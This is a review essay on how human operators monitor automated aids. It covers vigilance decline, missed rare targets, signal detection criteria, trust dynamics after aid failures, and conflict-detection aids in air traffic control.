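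Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a model in 2010 linking complacency to biases in attention and a loss of situation awareness. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, objected that such models are circular because we infer the loss of awareness from the operator's wrong response, then use that loss to explain the response. John Flach had made the same point about situation awareness in 1995. Measuring attention separately, for instance by recording eye movements before the failure occurs, would avoid this circularity.

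In 2024, de Winter and Eisma cited the folk-model critique as part of a broader attack on human factors research. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, answered that the 2008 reply had "thoroughly debunked" the critique. They pointed to a review of 243 studies in which Endsley found an average correlation of 0.46 between objective measures of situation awareness and performance. De Winter and Eisma had relied on other reviews, by Bakdash and colleagues, which found weaker correlations. Even at 0.46, awareness would account for only about a fifth of the variation in performance, and Endsley was reviewing evidence for a construct that she had done much to develop. None of this settles whether complacency explains anything. If a researcher reports how often people checked, what they gave up to check and how often they should have checked, calling the behaviour complacency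 adds little.

### Looking without seeing

Looking elsewhere does not seem to be the only reason people miss failures. In the original gauge experiments, the automated task was to one side of the tracking task. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved it to the centre of the screen, where people would be looking. Twelve non-pilots did the usual three tasks, half with a steady aid and half with an alternating one. Those with the steady aid again monitored poorly, and those with the alternating aid did not.

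Duley and colleagues (1997) superimposed the automated display on the tracking task, so that the gauges were in the same part of the visual field as the target. They still found the effect, so the distance people had to move their eyes was not the main obstacle. People were apparently failing to attend to gauges nearly in front of them.

People can look directly at something unexpected and fail to notice it. Fischer, Haines and Price (1980) had airline pilots land a simulator using a head-up display, which projects flight data onto the view through the windscreen. Some pilots never noticed an airliner on the runway ahead, although they were looking at the runway through the display. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small nodules, and added to the last scan a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't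 report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it.

The radiologists weren't searching for anything like a gorilla, whereas people in a gauge experiment should be looking for a displaced pointer, so the radiologists' error may be more extreme. It does show that people can look at something without taking it in. Eye-movement records, which researchers have also collected from controllers, therefore can't establish what a person noticed. The error also complicates estimates of how long checking takes, because a one-second glance may not amount to a check.

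### Time on watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate why radar operators were missing targets. In his test, a pointer moved around a blank clock face one step each second. Twelve times in every half-hour it jumped two steps, and the observer had to press a key each time. Observers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the fourth, so most of the decline came within the first hour. Later researchers have found a similar decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks.

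In her essay on the ironies of automation, Bainbridge (1983) concluded from this research that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. This is a fair warning to designers of monitoring jobs, but it overstates Mackworth's result, since his observers were still catching 72% of the signals at the end of two hours. In Thackray and Touchstone's air traffic task, about three-quarters of the students caught the late conflict, with or without the aid.

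The decline has two main explanations. On the underload account, monitoring gives people too little to do, so their attention drifts to something more interesting. On the depletion account, monitoring is hard work and uses up some limited mental resource faster than the person can replace it. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argue for depletion in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008). People rate vigilance tasks as demanding and report more stress afterward, and their performance declines more steeply when the task is harder. These results would be unexpected if the task were merely too easy, although boredom can be stressful too.

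A second task should speed up depletion but relieve underload, so the two accounts predict opposite effects on detection. *Boring and Demanding* describes an experiment in which people watched a 45-minute video from a partially automated car and reported hazardous vehicles. Some had a second task related to driving, some had one unrelated to driving, and some had none. Detection declined over the drive, but less so for people with the unrelated task. Simple depletion can't explain this benefit, and if underload were the only cause, the driving-related task should have helped too. Both processes may be at work, and the balance probably depends on the job.

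Mind wandering, or thinking about something other than the task, fits the underload account best. Gouraud and colleagues cite estimates that people's minds wander between 24% and 60% of the time, and more when a task is long, easy or familiar. In one of the studies they review, Casner and Schooler had pilots fly approaches in a simulator and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about. With more automation and nothing to operate, the pilots spent more time on unrelated thoughts. They could have used the time to plan the rest of the flight, but often didn't.

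Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency and mind wandering reinforce each other. Trusting the aid may free up attention, which then wanders, or the operator's mind may wander first and leave them more willing to trust the aid. They say the evidence doesn't yet favour either order. They also cite Mosier and colleagues' analysis of NASA incident reports, in which 77% of the incidents with suspected over-reliance on automation involved a probable vigilance failure. That figure is weak evidence, because analysts judged both the over-reliance and the vigilance failure after they knew something had gone wrong.

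Microsleeps, in which a person falls asleep for a few seconds, account for a substantial part of lapses under some conditions (Buckley, 2016). Buckley describes a study by Innes and colleagues in which the number of microsleeps people had during a long tracking task was not significantly related to their lapses on a standard reaction-time test. A person may therefore be prone to one and not the other, so a reaction-time test won't necessarily identify the operators who are nodding off.

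Physiological measures may help researchers detect lost vigilance without waiting for operators to miss a failure. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, recorded brain activity in 13 students doing a reaction-time task and in ten professional controllers handling simulated Munich traffic. One of the controllers' 45-minute scenarios was almost fully automated, so they had little to do but supervise. The electrical signals that tracked vigilance in the students also tracked it in the controllers, and a classifier based on them identified changes in the controllers' vigilance with up to 84% accuracy. Researchers would still have to show that controllers miss more failures when this measure falls.

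### Rare targets

The effects of time and rarity are hard to separate, because dull watches are usually those in which little happens. Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich separated them in work that Maguire (2021) describes in *Human attention secrets cracked in bid to avoid digital-age disasters*. People watched moving dots and had to intervene when one was about to hit an object, a task similar to conflict detection. When these targets were rare, people missed more of them and reacted more slowly as the session went on. When they were frequent, performance held up over the same period, so time on watch alone was not enough to cause a decline in this task.

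People also miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, even without a long watch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools among overlapping objects on a noisy background, much like airport screeners checking X-rays of bags. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when 10% of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, although the tools were equally hard to see in all three conditions.

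Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) showed that when targets become rare, people in such experiments give up sooner on each image and require more evidence before calling something a target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) thought that much of the effect might simply come from people pressing "no" hundreds of times in a row and then pressing it again before they can stop themselves. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, the excess misses at low prevalence largely disappeared. Wolfe's group tried the same correction with more realistic baggage images and still found many misses, so hasty keypresses explain some of the effect in easy searches but not all of it in hard ones.

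The effect also appears in professional work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12%. In an earlier laboratory study, Gur and colleagues (2003) found no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy when abnormalities ranged from 2% to 28% of the cases, but their measure of accuracy did not depend on how willing a reader was to call a case abnormal. The two results are compatible if rarity mainly changes that willingness.

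These experiments varied how often a target was present, not how often an aid failed. They are relevant to aids because a good aid removes most of the targets that the operator would otherwise find. Suppose 30 of 3,000 pairs of aircraft are in conflict, so that 1 pair in 100 is a target without an aid. If an aid correctly marks 29 of those conflicts, the controller is looking for one conflict among the remaining 2,971 pairs. The missed conflict is no harder to see than before, but targets are now about 30 times rarer.

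### How much evidence to require

Signal detection theory gives the size of the effect for an operator who makes the best possible decisions. Each time the operator looks, they perceive some amount of evidence that the aid has failed, such as how far a pointer seems to be from the centre. Perception is noisy, so this amount varies even when nothing is wrong. The theory assumes that the amount follows a bell curve whether or not the aid has failed, with the same spread but a higher average when it has. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The response criterion is the amount of evidence at which the operator reports a failure.

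If a missed failure and a false report are equally bad, the operator should report a failure only when the evidence is at least β times as likely under a failure as under normal working, where

β = P(no failure) / P(failure).

The criterion is then *d′*/2 + ln(β)/*d′* above the average for normal working. If *d′* is 2 and failures occur on 20% of occasions, β is 4 and the criterion is 1 + 0.69 = 1.69. The average for a failure is 2, so the evidence exceeds the criterion in about 62% of failures. If failures occur on 1% of occasions, β is 99 and the criterion rises to 3.30, which the evidence exceeds in only about 10% of failures.

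| Failures | β | Best criterion | Detection rate | False reports when the aid is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 20% | 4 | 1.69 | 62% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.47 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 99 | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

Sensitivity is the same in every row. The ideal operator isn't tired, bored or complacent, and still misses nine in ten failures when they occur on 1% of occasions. Keeping the criterion at 1.00 would catch 84% of them, but every 100 occasions would produce about 16 false reports and, on average, less than one correct report.

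The 10% figure depends on treating the two errors as equally bad, which they seldom are in safety work. If a miss is worse, β is multiplied by the loss from a false report divided by the loss from a miss. If a false report loses 10 seconds and a miss loses 600, as before, β at a 1% failure rate falls from 99 to 1.65, and the best detection rate rises to 77%. An operator who believes that a miss would be a disaster and that nobody will mind a false report should catch most failures even when they are rare, but should catch fewer if a supervisor complains about needless interventions.

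People also shift their criterion less than the formula predicts, although they shift it in the predicted direction. If sensitivity stayed constant in the 2005 search experiment, the rise in misses from 7% to 30% corresponds to a shift of about 0.95 standard deviations. The ideal shift between 50% and 1% prevalence would be 2.3 with *d′* = 2, or 1.5 with *d′* = 3.

The conflict example shows how an aid can lower detection in this way. Suppose the controller is very good at telling conflicts from safe pairs, with *d′* = 4, and misses and false alarms are equally bad. Without the aid, when 1 pair in 100 is in conflict, the ideal detection rate is 80%. The aid leaves one conflict among 2,971 unmarked pairs, and the ideal detection rate for that conflict is 50%.

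Missing failures can lead an operator to miss more of them, because an operator who doesn't notice failures will underestimate how common they are. The steady, reliable gauge aid had a failure rate of 12.5%, and at *d′* = 2 the ideal operator would catch 51% of its failures. Someone who notices only a third of them will think the rate is about 4%, and an operator using the best criterion for a 4% rate would catch only about 29%. The operator would then notice still fewer failures and might raise the criterion again.

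### Telling a stricter criterion from lost vigilance

Researchers need to count false reports as well as missed failures to tell lower sensitivity from greater caution about reporting. Suppose an operator's detection rate falls from 84% to 62% during a session. If false reports also fall, from 16% to 4.5%, sensitivity (*d′*) is still 2 and the operator has only become more cautious. If false reports stay at 16%, *d′* has dropped to about 1.3, and the operator has become worse at telling failures from normal working.

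In a 1979 review of the vigilance decrement, Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell over time mainly when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In other tasks, most of the decline came from a change in criterion, meaning how readily people reported a signal. By this rule, a controller watching slow traffic with all the altitudes on display should lose little sensitivity.

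The method works badly when false reports are very rare, as they usually are with a reliable aid. A fall in the false-report rate from 0.5% to 0.05% is a large shift in criterion, but in a session with 200 occasions it means a change from about one false report to none. When false reports are already near zero, they can hardly fall further as detections fall, so a change of criterion looks like a loss of sensitivity. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many apparent losses of sensitivity come from this problem.

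McCarley and Yamani (2021) partly solved this problem by varying the strength of the signals. A person with a stricter criterion misses more weak signals but still catches the obvious ones, while a person whose attention has lapsed misses some of the obvious ones too. They found evidence that, as a watch goes on, the criterion becomes stricter, sensitivity falls and complete lapses become more common. An experimenter studying an aid could similarly make some of its failures obvious and others subtle.

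The explanations also differ in what should happen to the operator's eyes, to false reports and after a rest.

| Explanation | Eyes during a missed failure | False reports as detection falls | Effect of a short rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on other tasks | Mostly elsewhere | Little change, or fewer | Little |
| Looking without seeing | On or near the failure | Little change | Uncertain |
| Stricter criterion | Often on the failure, but briefly | Fewer | Little |
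| Lost vigilance | Anywhere | Steady or more | Detection recovers |

Another test is to expose people to a burst of frequent failures, which changes what they expect without giving them any rest. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) tried the equivalent with 125 newly trained airport screeners, who searched simulated bags in five blocks. At most 5% of the bags contained a threat in every block except the fourth, when half of them did and the screeners learned after each bag whether they had been right. The screeners found more of the threats in the last block than in the first three and used a more lenient criterion for reporting them, whereas tiredness from working longer would have had the opposite effect. The result resembles the benefit of alternating reliability in the gauge experiments, and it is part of the reasoning behind planting artificial failures in working systems.

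## How trust grows, drops and recovers around a failure

The burst of threats probably improved the airport screeners' searches by changing what they expected to find. With an automated aid, that expectation is trust, which researchers can track by asking people for ratings throughout a session. Trust usually rises slowly while the aid works, falls sharply at a failure and recovers over a run of correct results. The rise and fall are well documented, but the evidence that operators miss failures because their trust has risen too high is weak and partly contradictory.

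### Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray used a simulated juice pasteurisation plant to track operators' trust. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments. Operators managed two pumps and a heater, and could run each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Sometimes a fault made a control depart from its setting, so an operator who asked for a flow of 14 got noticeably more or less. Operators rated their trust after each trial, a period of running the plant. In the first experiment, a fault affected their ratings for several trials.

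Lee and Moray (1992) fitted a time-series model to the ratings, meaning an equation that predicts each rating from the previous one and from recent events. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the fitted values:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

T is trust on a scale from 1 to 10, and *t* is the trial number. F is the size of the fault, from 0 for no fault to 4 for an average error of 35%. P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. The first term means that 57% of the previous trial's trust carries over. The next two mean that a fault lowers trust at once and some of this loss reverses on the following trial. The last two relate trust to the plant's performance.

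If performance is steady at 80% with no faults, the equation settles at a trust of 9.1. If the largest fault then occurs for one trial and performance drops to 60%, trust falls to 4.9. If everything then returns to normal, trust rises to 8.2 on the next trial, then 8.6, then 8.8. More than three-quarters of the loss comes back on that first trial, and the rest takes several more.

A persistent fault reduces trust more. Even if the operator compensates well enough to keep performance at 80%, trust falls to about 5.0, because the equation includes a separate term for the fault. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) cite similar findings in *Understanding Is Key*. Small errors greatly reduced trust even when they did not affect performance, and further increases in the size of an error had less and less effect.

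The equation can't hold across the whole scale, because with performance steady at 100% it gives a trust of 11.4, above the maximum rating. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding events from two or three trials back did not improve the fit. In this model, then, a long record of good service does not reduce the trust lost after a fault. A newcomer and a veteran who both start at 9.1 lose the same amount of trust after the same fault.

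Raeth and Reising adapted the equation for combat pilots by adding a longer memory and a term for danger. In their simulated mission with two failures, trust fell to 42% of the maximum for an inexperienced pilot and 45% for an experienced one. They calculated these figures from their own assumptions and collected no ratings from pilots.

Lee's second experiment, which Lee and Moray published in 1994, linked trust to operators' behaviour. A model combining trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias towards manual or automatic control explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use of the three controllers. Operators tended to take over when their confidence in their own control exceeded their trust in the automatic control. After the same drop in trust, one operator may therefore switch to manual control while another, who is less sure of doing better, keeps using the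 aid.

### Why one failure moves trust so far

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) collected trust ratings after every event instead of after long trials. Seventy-five people memorised a series of images, then tried to pick the familiar image from each of 40 pairs. For each pair, they answered alone, saw an aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and rated their trust in the aid. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did. Trust fell further after a failure if the person's final answer was also wrong, and rose more after a success if their first answer had been wrong.

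This looks like a bias against failures. However, anyone who already expects the aid to be right will learn more from a failure than from another success, even if they count both equally. A simple learning model shows the size of the effect. Suppose an operator begins by considering every reliability from 0 to 100% equally likely. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the reliability the operator should expect is

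(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

After 40 correct outcomes and no failures, the estimate is 41/42, or 0.976. One failure lowers it to 41/43, or 0.953, whereas one more success would have raised it only to 0.977. The failure moves the estimate 41 times as far as the success would have, and it takes 41 further successes to return to 0.976.

Suppose the operator counts a failure as ten failures. The estimate falls to 41/52, or 0.788, and recovery takes 410 successes. The even starting point and the weight of ten are illustrative, because nobody has measured either for air traffic controllers. To show that people give failures extra weight, a researcher has to fit separate weights for successes and failures and compare them. Guo and Yang (2021) used a model of this form, with separate weights for each person. *Computational Modeling of the Dynamics of Human Trust During Human-Machine Interactions*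 (2019) instead models trust as depending on a person's experience, accumulated trust and expectation bias.

An operator may also have good practical reasons to respond faster to failures than to recoveries. Riley suggested to Raeth and Reising that a pilot who can do a task by hand will switch a failing aid off quickly but be slow to switch it back on. The aid saves such a pilot only some effort, so the pilot loses little by waiting to see whether it has recovered. Someone who studied only the switching might mistake this caution for a lasting loss of trust.

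In the simple model, an early failure lowers the estimate much more than a late one. One failure lowers it from 0.833 to 0.714 after four successes, but only from 0.9975 to 0.9950 after 400. An experienced operator who learned this way would hardly react to a failure, even if the aid had just become much worse. Lee and Moray's equation gives the opposite result because it counts only the previous trial. Researchers could distinguish the two by changing an aid's reliability partway through a session and watching how quickly people's estimates follow.

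### How fast people track a change in reliability

Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared several learning models using data from three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. They excluded 20 people who did not seem to take the judgements seriously, which left 240 students. Each student classified vessels on a map into six types using a set of rules. The student answered first, then saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. After learning the correct answer, the student moved a slider to answer the question "what is the probability that the automation's next classification will be correct?"

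This question is about reliability, which is only one part of trust, but it has the advantage of a right answer. Nobody warned the students when the aid's reliability changed.

| Experiment | Decisions | The aid's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 90% or 60% for the first 40 decisions, then 75% |
| 2 | 160 | Steady at 75%, or switching between 95% and 55% every 40 decisions |
| 3 | 160 | 90% for 40 decisions, then 70%, 50% or 30% for 40, then 90% again |

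On average, people's estimates moved towards the true reliability but never fully caught up with it. The most recent outcome also had a large effect on their estimates. The simple model above can't produce this effect, because it gives the first outcome of the session as much weight as the latest. Among people for whom one model clearly fit best, the simple model was the best fit for at most 9% in any condition.

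A delta rule did much better. After each outcome, the person moves their estimate a fixed fraction (the learning rate) of the way towards 1 if the aid was right, or towards 0 if it was wrong. The best model overall has two such estimates, one slow and one fast. The person normally reports the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, because a gap that large suggests that something has changed. This model ranked first in seven of the eight conditions.

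The fitted slow learning rate averaged between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on the condition. At 0.03, a person needs 23 decisions to close half of the gap between an old estimate and a new level of reliability, and 40 decisions to close 70% of it. At 0.01, 40 decisions close only a third of the gap. The fitted fast rate averaged between 0.11 and 0.44. At 0.35, two decisions close more than half of the gap.

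These rates can be set beside the illustrative weights. In the following table, every rule starts from an expected reliability of 0.976.

| Learning rule | After one failure | Successes needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome counts equally, after 40 successes | 0.953 | 41 |
| Same, but a failure counts tenfold | 0.788 | 410 |
| Delta rule, learning rate 0.03 | 0.947 | 27 |
| Delta rule, learning rate 0.35 | 0.634 | 7 |

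Weighting a failure ten times as heavily as a success makes trust drop sharply and recover very slowly. Under a delta rule with one learning rate for both outcomes, a sharp drop always comes with a quick recovery, because people who respond strongly to a failure respond just as strongly to the successes that follow. Strickland and colleagues' results show that people can react strongly to a failure without giving it extra weight. Whether failures do carry extra weight remains untested there, because the study used the same learning rate for both outcomes.

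With two estimates, a second failure may matter much more than the first. In the group in Experiment 1 whose aid began at 90%, the average values were a starting estimate of 0.78, learning rates of 0.03 and 0.35, and a threshold of 0.31. With these values, the slow estimate is 0.93 after 40 successes and the fast one is practically 1. One failure lowers them to 0.91 and 0.65. The difference is below the threshold, so the person reports the slow estimate, 0.91, and appears almost unmoved. If the next outcome is also a failure, the estimates fall to 0.88 and 0.42, and the person now reports the fast one, 0.42. A single success then brings the two close enough together for the report to jump back to 0.88. People varied a lot around these averages, though, and many in the experiments reacted strongly to a single failure.

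People also learned in different ways. Some revised their estimates in occasional steps instead of after every outcome, and others didn't seem to learn at all. In the condition where reliability fell from 90% to 70% and then recovered, a model with no learning best described 47% of the participants for whom one model clearly fit best. A smooth decline in average trust may therefore describe few of the individual participants.

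The participants in these experiments learned after every decision whether the aid had been right, and they had no other tasks. An operator who supervises an aid while managing traffic often gets no such feedback. Strickland and colleagues think busy operators may also stop updating their estimate of the aid for a while and rely on their earlier one. The experiments are also too short to show what happens over a career. Renata and Lee point out in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* that studies of whether trust in automation converges typically last only hours or days.

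### Whether the first failure is special

In the first-failure effect, operators respond worse to the first failure they meet than to later ones. The reasoning is that if a failure changes what people expect, they should handle the next one better.

The simple learning model can produce such an effect when checking takes time or effort. In the earlier example, checking was worthwhile only if the aid failed more than once in 60 times. An operator who has seen 100 correct results and no failures estimates the failure rate at 1 in 102, and so doesn't check. The operator misses the first failure and learns of it afterwards. The estimate then rises to 2 in 103, or about 1 in 52, which makes checking worthwhile, so the operator will be checking if a second failure comes soon afterwards.

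But after 18 more successes, the operator's estimate of the failure rate falls back below 1 in 60, and the operator stops checking again. A second failure after that would surprise the operator as much as the first. If the operator counts each failure as ten, it takes 549 successes before the checking stops. Whether an experiment shows a first-failure effect may therefore depend on how far apart its failures are and how heavily people weigh them.

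Merlo, Wickens and Yeh found the effect when people searched for targets with an aid that showed them where to look. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) also reported supporting results. Their participants chose which unit should engage an enemy target, with advice that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when the aid was right 80% of the time, which fits the idea that an unexpected failure is harder to handle. But Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000) did not find the effect with pilots whose cockpit display predicted the paths of nearby aircraft.

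The aids and tasks differed so much that the disagreement isn't surprising. Within a session, people are also fresher but less practiced at the first failure than at later ones, which can hide or imitate a first-failure effect. In Thackray and Touchstone's air traffic task, students with an aid took 14 seconds longer than students without one to find the first conflict the aid missed, but only 2 seconds longer to find the second. The gap shrank mainly because the unaided students slowed down. The aided students were almost as slow the second time, so the effect would have been nearly invisible without the unaided group.

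Some people may treat a single failure as a fluke. Raeth and Reising describe an experiment by Riley in which danger had no effect on trust until after the aid had failed a second time. That would fit the model with two estimates, in which a person can dismiss one failure and react sharply to the next. People who respond like this might handle the third failure better than the second, and comparing only the first failure with the average of the rest would obscure that difference.

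### The claim that high trust causes misses

High trust would cause missed failures only if people who trust the aid more also check it less, and by enough to miss failures. Lee's fourth experiment supports the first condition, since operators looked more often at automatic controllers they didn't trust. However, those controllers may also have had more activity that needed watching.

Balfe and colleagues looked for the same relation among railway signallers in Britain who supervised a system that sets routes for trains. All had at least five years' experience with it. An observer sat with each signaller for 90 minutes and recorded their activity every five seconds. Signallers spent an average of 48% of the time only monitoring, with a range of 16% to 73%. After leaving out repeated and disrupted observations, the researchers compared questionnaire answers from 19 people.

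Signallers who intervened the least reported higher trust in the system and said they understood it better. Trust may have led them to leave the system alone, or they may have understood it well enough to know when it needed help. Signallers who monitored the least did not trust the system more than those who monitored the most.

The comparisons are too small to settle much. With eight signallers in the low-monitoring group and six in the high, the study would usually have missed a difference of less than about one and a half standard deviations. The researchers also tested each of the questionnaire's 19 statements against three kinds of activity. About three of those 57 tests would be significant by chance, and nine were. The researchers planted no failures, so the study could not measure whether signallers would detect one.

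The older correlation between trust and detection is weak. Bagheri and Jamieson found a correlation of −0.39 in the gauge task, which would mean that trust accounts for about 15% of the variation in detection. With 24 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.69 to 0.02, so it includes zero.

Missing failures might also have led people to trust the aid more. People in the gauge experiments never learned of the faults they missed, so someone who missed most of the failures had good reason to trust an aid that seemed almost never to fail. Those who missed more failures would therefore have tended to report higher trust, even if trust had no influence on where people looked.

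### Ratings taken just before a missed conflict

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) measured trust before the failure and compared people with themselves, both of which help to show whether trust affects detection. In their study, 204 students controlled simulated air traffic for three half-hour periods. The students accepted aircraft into a sector, handed them off as they left and prevented conflicts with the help of an aid. The display typically showed about eight aircraft at a time.

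Half of the students had an aid that highlighted every pair of aircraft converging at the same altitude. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the student still had to work out which ones were in conflict. The other half had an aid that resolved conflicts by itself, telling one of the aircraft to climb 1,000 feet. Both aids failed on the same six of the 30 conflicts, two in each half-hour, leaving the student to find and resolve them. If the student didn't act in time, an alarm sounded and the aircraft turned yellow.

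The simulation paused every three minutes, and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the last two ratings before each failure and subtracted the person's average for the whole session. They also compared each person's average with everybody else's. This let them test separately whether more trusting people miss more failures and whether a person misses more failures when their trust is unusually high for them.

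Neither claim held. People with higher average trust were neither more nor less likely to resolve the missed conflicts. When a person's trust was one point above their own average, they were more likely to resolve the next missed conflict, by a factor of 1.36. The factor comes from a logistic model, so it most likely applies to the odds, in which case someone who would normally resolve 70% of the missed conflicts would resolve about 76%.

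Workload and fatigue had the expected effects. The table below shows how a rise of one point above a person's own average changed the odds of resolving a conflict the aid had missed.

| Rise of one point in | Both aids together | Aid that highlights | Aid that acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Divided by 1.75 | Divided by 2.02 | Divided by 1.51 |
| Fatigue | Divided by 1.40 | Divided by 1.71 | No significant effect |
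| Trust | Multiplied by 1.36 | Multiplied by 1.54 | No significant effect |

Griffiths and colleagues tested whether trust helped more with one aid than the other and found no evidence that it did. In separate analyses of each aid, trust seemed to help only with the one that highlights pairs, but this may reflect the smaller amount of data in each half more than a real difference.

The differences between the two groups fit the traditional view better. Students with the aid that acted trusted it more and took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, though both groups resolved about the same number. This does not show that trust caused the delay, because that aid also gave students far less reason to examine pairs of aircraft. Among people using the same kind of aid, trust did not predict response time.

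In their 2022 study, Griffiths and colleagues tested 102 students with the aid that acts. Students tended to intervene more slowly when their trust rose, particularly if they already trusted the aid more than most. Among these more trusting students, each extra point of trust was associated with a delay of 9.79 seconds. The 2025 experiment tested another 102 students with the same aid and did not reproduce this association. The 2025 students reported more workload and fatigue and had spent an hour judging pairs of aircraft beforehand, but they responded to the missed conflicts about as accurately and quickly as the 2022 students.

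### Calibration and measurement

Griffiths and colleagues think the rise in accuracy may reflect better calibration, meaning a closer match between trust and what the aid can do. A student who has learned which pairs the aid highlights may feel more confident working with it and notice sooner when it leaves one out. High trust would then mean that students know what the aid will do, rather than that they think they can stop watching it. The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result and did not measure how well students could predict the aid's errors. The trust scale from 1 to 10 also has no correct rating for an aid that is right 80% of the time. Asking people for the chance that the next result will be correct, as in the vessel experiments, would show whether they expected too much.

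Workload could also explain the link between trust and accuracy. The researchers fitted a separate model for each rating, so the figure for trust is not adjusted for how busy the person felt. If students trusted the aid less and missed more conflicts when they were struggling, trust would predict accuracy without affecting it. Time could have a similar effect, because the main model had no term for elapsed time. If trust and accuracy both declined over the three half-hours, they would be correlated for that reason alone.

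The alarm may also explain why this result is the opposite of that in the gauge experiments. A student who missed a conflict heard the alarm and presumably trusted the aid less afterwards. If the same student then missed the next conflict, low trust would come before a miss. In the gauge experiments, missing a failure did not lower the operator's trust. The relation between trust and detection could therefore change sign depending on whether people find out what they missed, even if trust does not affect how they check.

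Response times are also hard to interpret because only resolved conflicts have them. Suppose a student normally resolves four of six missed conflicts in 20 seconds each and overlooks the other two. If the student then catches one of those two after 50 seconds, accuracy improves from four to five out of six, but the average time rises from 20 to 26 seconds. Higher trust could therefore go with slower intervention in one study and more accurate intervention in another without contradiction. Treating an unresolved conflict as a very late response would avoid the problem.

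The relation with trust could also be due to chance. Four ratings, two ways of comparing them and two outcomes give 16 main relations, not counting interactions. Four were significant, where about one would be expected by chance, and only one of those involved trust. A direct test would have to change trust without changing the aid, for example by telling people different reliability figures for identical aids. Repeated false alarms also lower trust, but both methods may change how people divide their attention even if trust plays no part.

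## Air traffic control: when a conflict aid misses a conflict

How much worse a controller does when an aid misses a conflict depends on how much of the search the aid was doing and how much the controller was still doing. Trust ratings can't show how large this drop in performance is.

### What the aid computes and what its silence means

Rein and colleagues describe two conflict aids that en-route controllers in the United States have. Conflict Alert projects each aircraft's current speed and heading two to three minutes ahead. If it predicts that two aircraft will lose separation, their labels flash on the radar display. Conflict Probe also uses the filed flight plan and any route changes the controller has cleared, so it can predict conflicts much further ahead.

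The aids can produce different results for the same pair of aircraft. If one aircraft is due to turn towards the other in five minutes, Conflict Alert gives no warning because the present heading is safe, while Conflict Probe shows a conflict because it uses the flight plan, which includes the turn. If a pilot strays from the filed route, Conflict Probe may be projecting the wrong path, and Conflict Alert may give the first warning.

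The absence of an alert is weaker evidence of safety the further ahead the probe is predicting. Suppose the probe predicts that two airliners on perpendicular tracks will pass 7 miles apart in 20 minutes, so it shows no conflict. If the forecast wind is wrong by 10 knots along one aircraft's track, that aircraft will be 3.3 miles from its predicted position. The two could then pass only 4.6 miles apart, which is a conflict. Over three minutes, the same wind error puts the aircraft only half a mile off.

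Errors of this kind usually delay the alert, because the software recalculates as the aircraft move. FAA engineers tested Conflict Probe on about 17,000 encounters, created by shifting the timing of recorded flights around Washington so that some aircraft would conflict. The probe eventually detected almost every conflict, so the engineers counted alerts that came too late as misses.

When the probe gives no warning, the controller can infer that no pair should lose separation within the look-ahead time, provided the data are right and everyone flies as planned. In 2012 the radar controller could often infer even less, because the probe's predictions appeared only on a second display, used by a data controller. Rein and colleagues thought that a controller working alone in heavy traffic would rarely or never look at that display. A radar display with no warnings could mean that the probe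 had predicted no conflict, or that it had predicted one and nobody had looked at the second display.

### Searching without the aid

When the aid misses a conflict, the controller has to find it among all the pairs of aircraft. Going from 11 aircraft to 17 raises the number of pairs from 55 to 136. Claudatos (2018), in *The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection*, describes how controllers keep this manageable. Eastbound aircraft normally fly at odd-numbered altitudes and westbound aircraft at even-numbered ones, which rules out many pairs at once. Controllers also group aircraft into familiar patterns, as experienced chess players do with pieces, and call this "maintaining the picture".

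Several of the experiments with professional controllers simulated Free Flight, a 1990s proposal under which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their aircraft apart, while controllers would mostly monitor. Conflicts could therefore occur anywhere in a sector, rather than mainly where established routes cross or merge.

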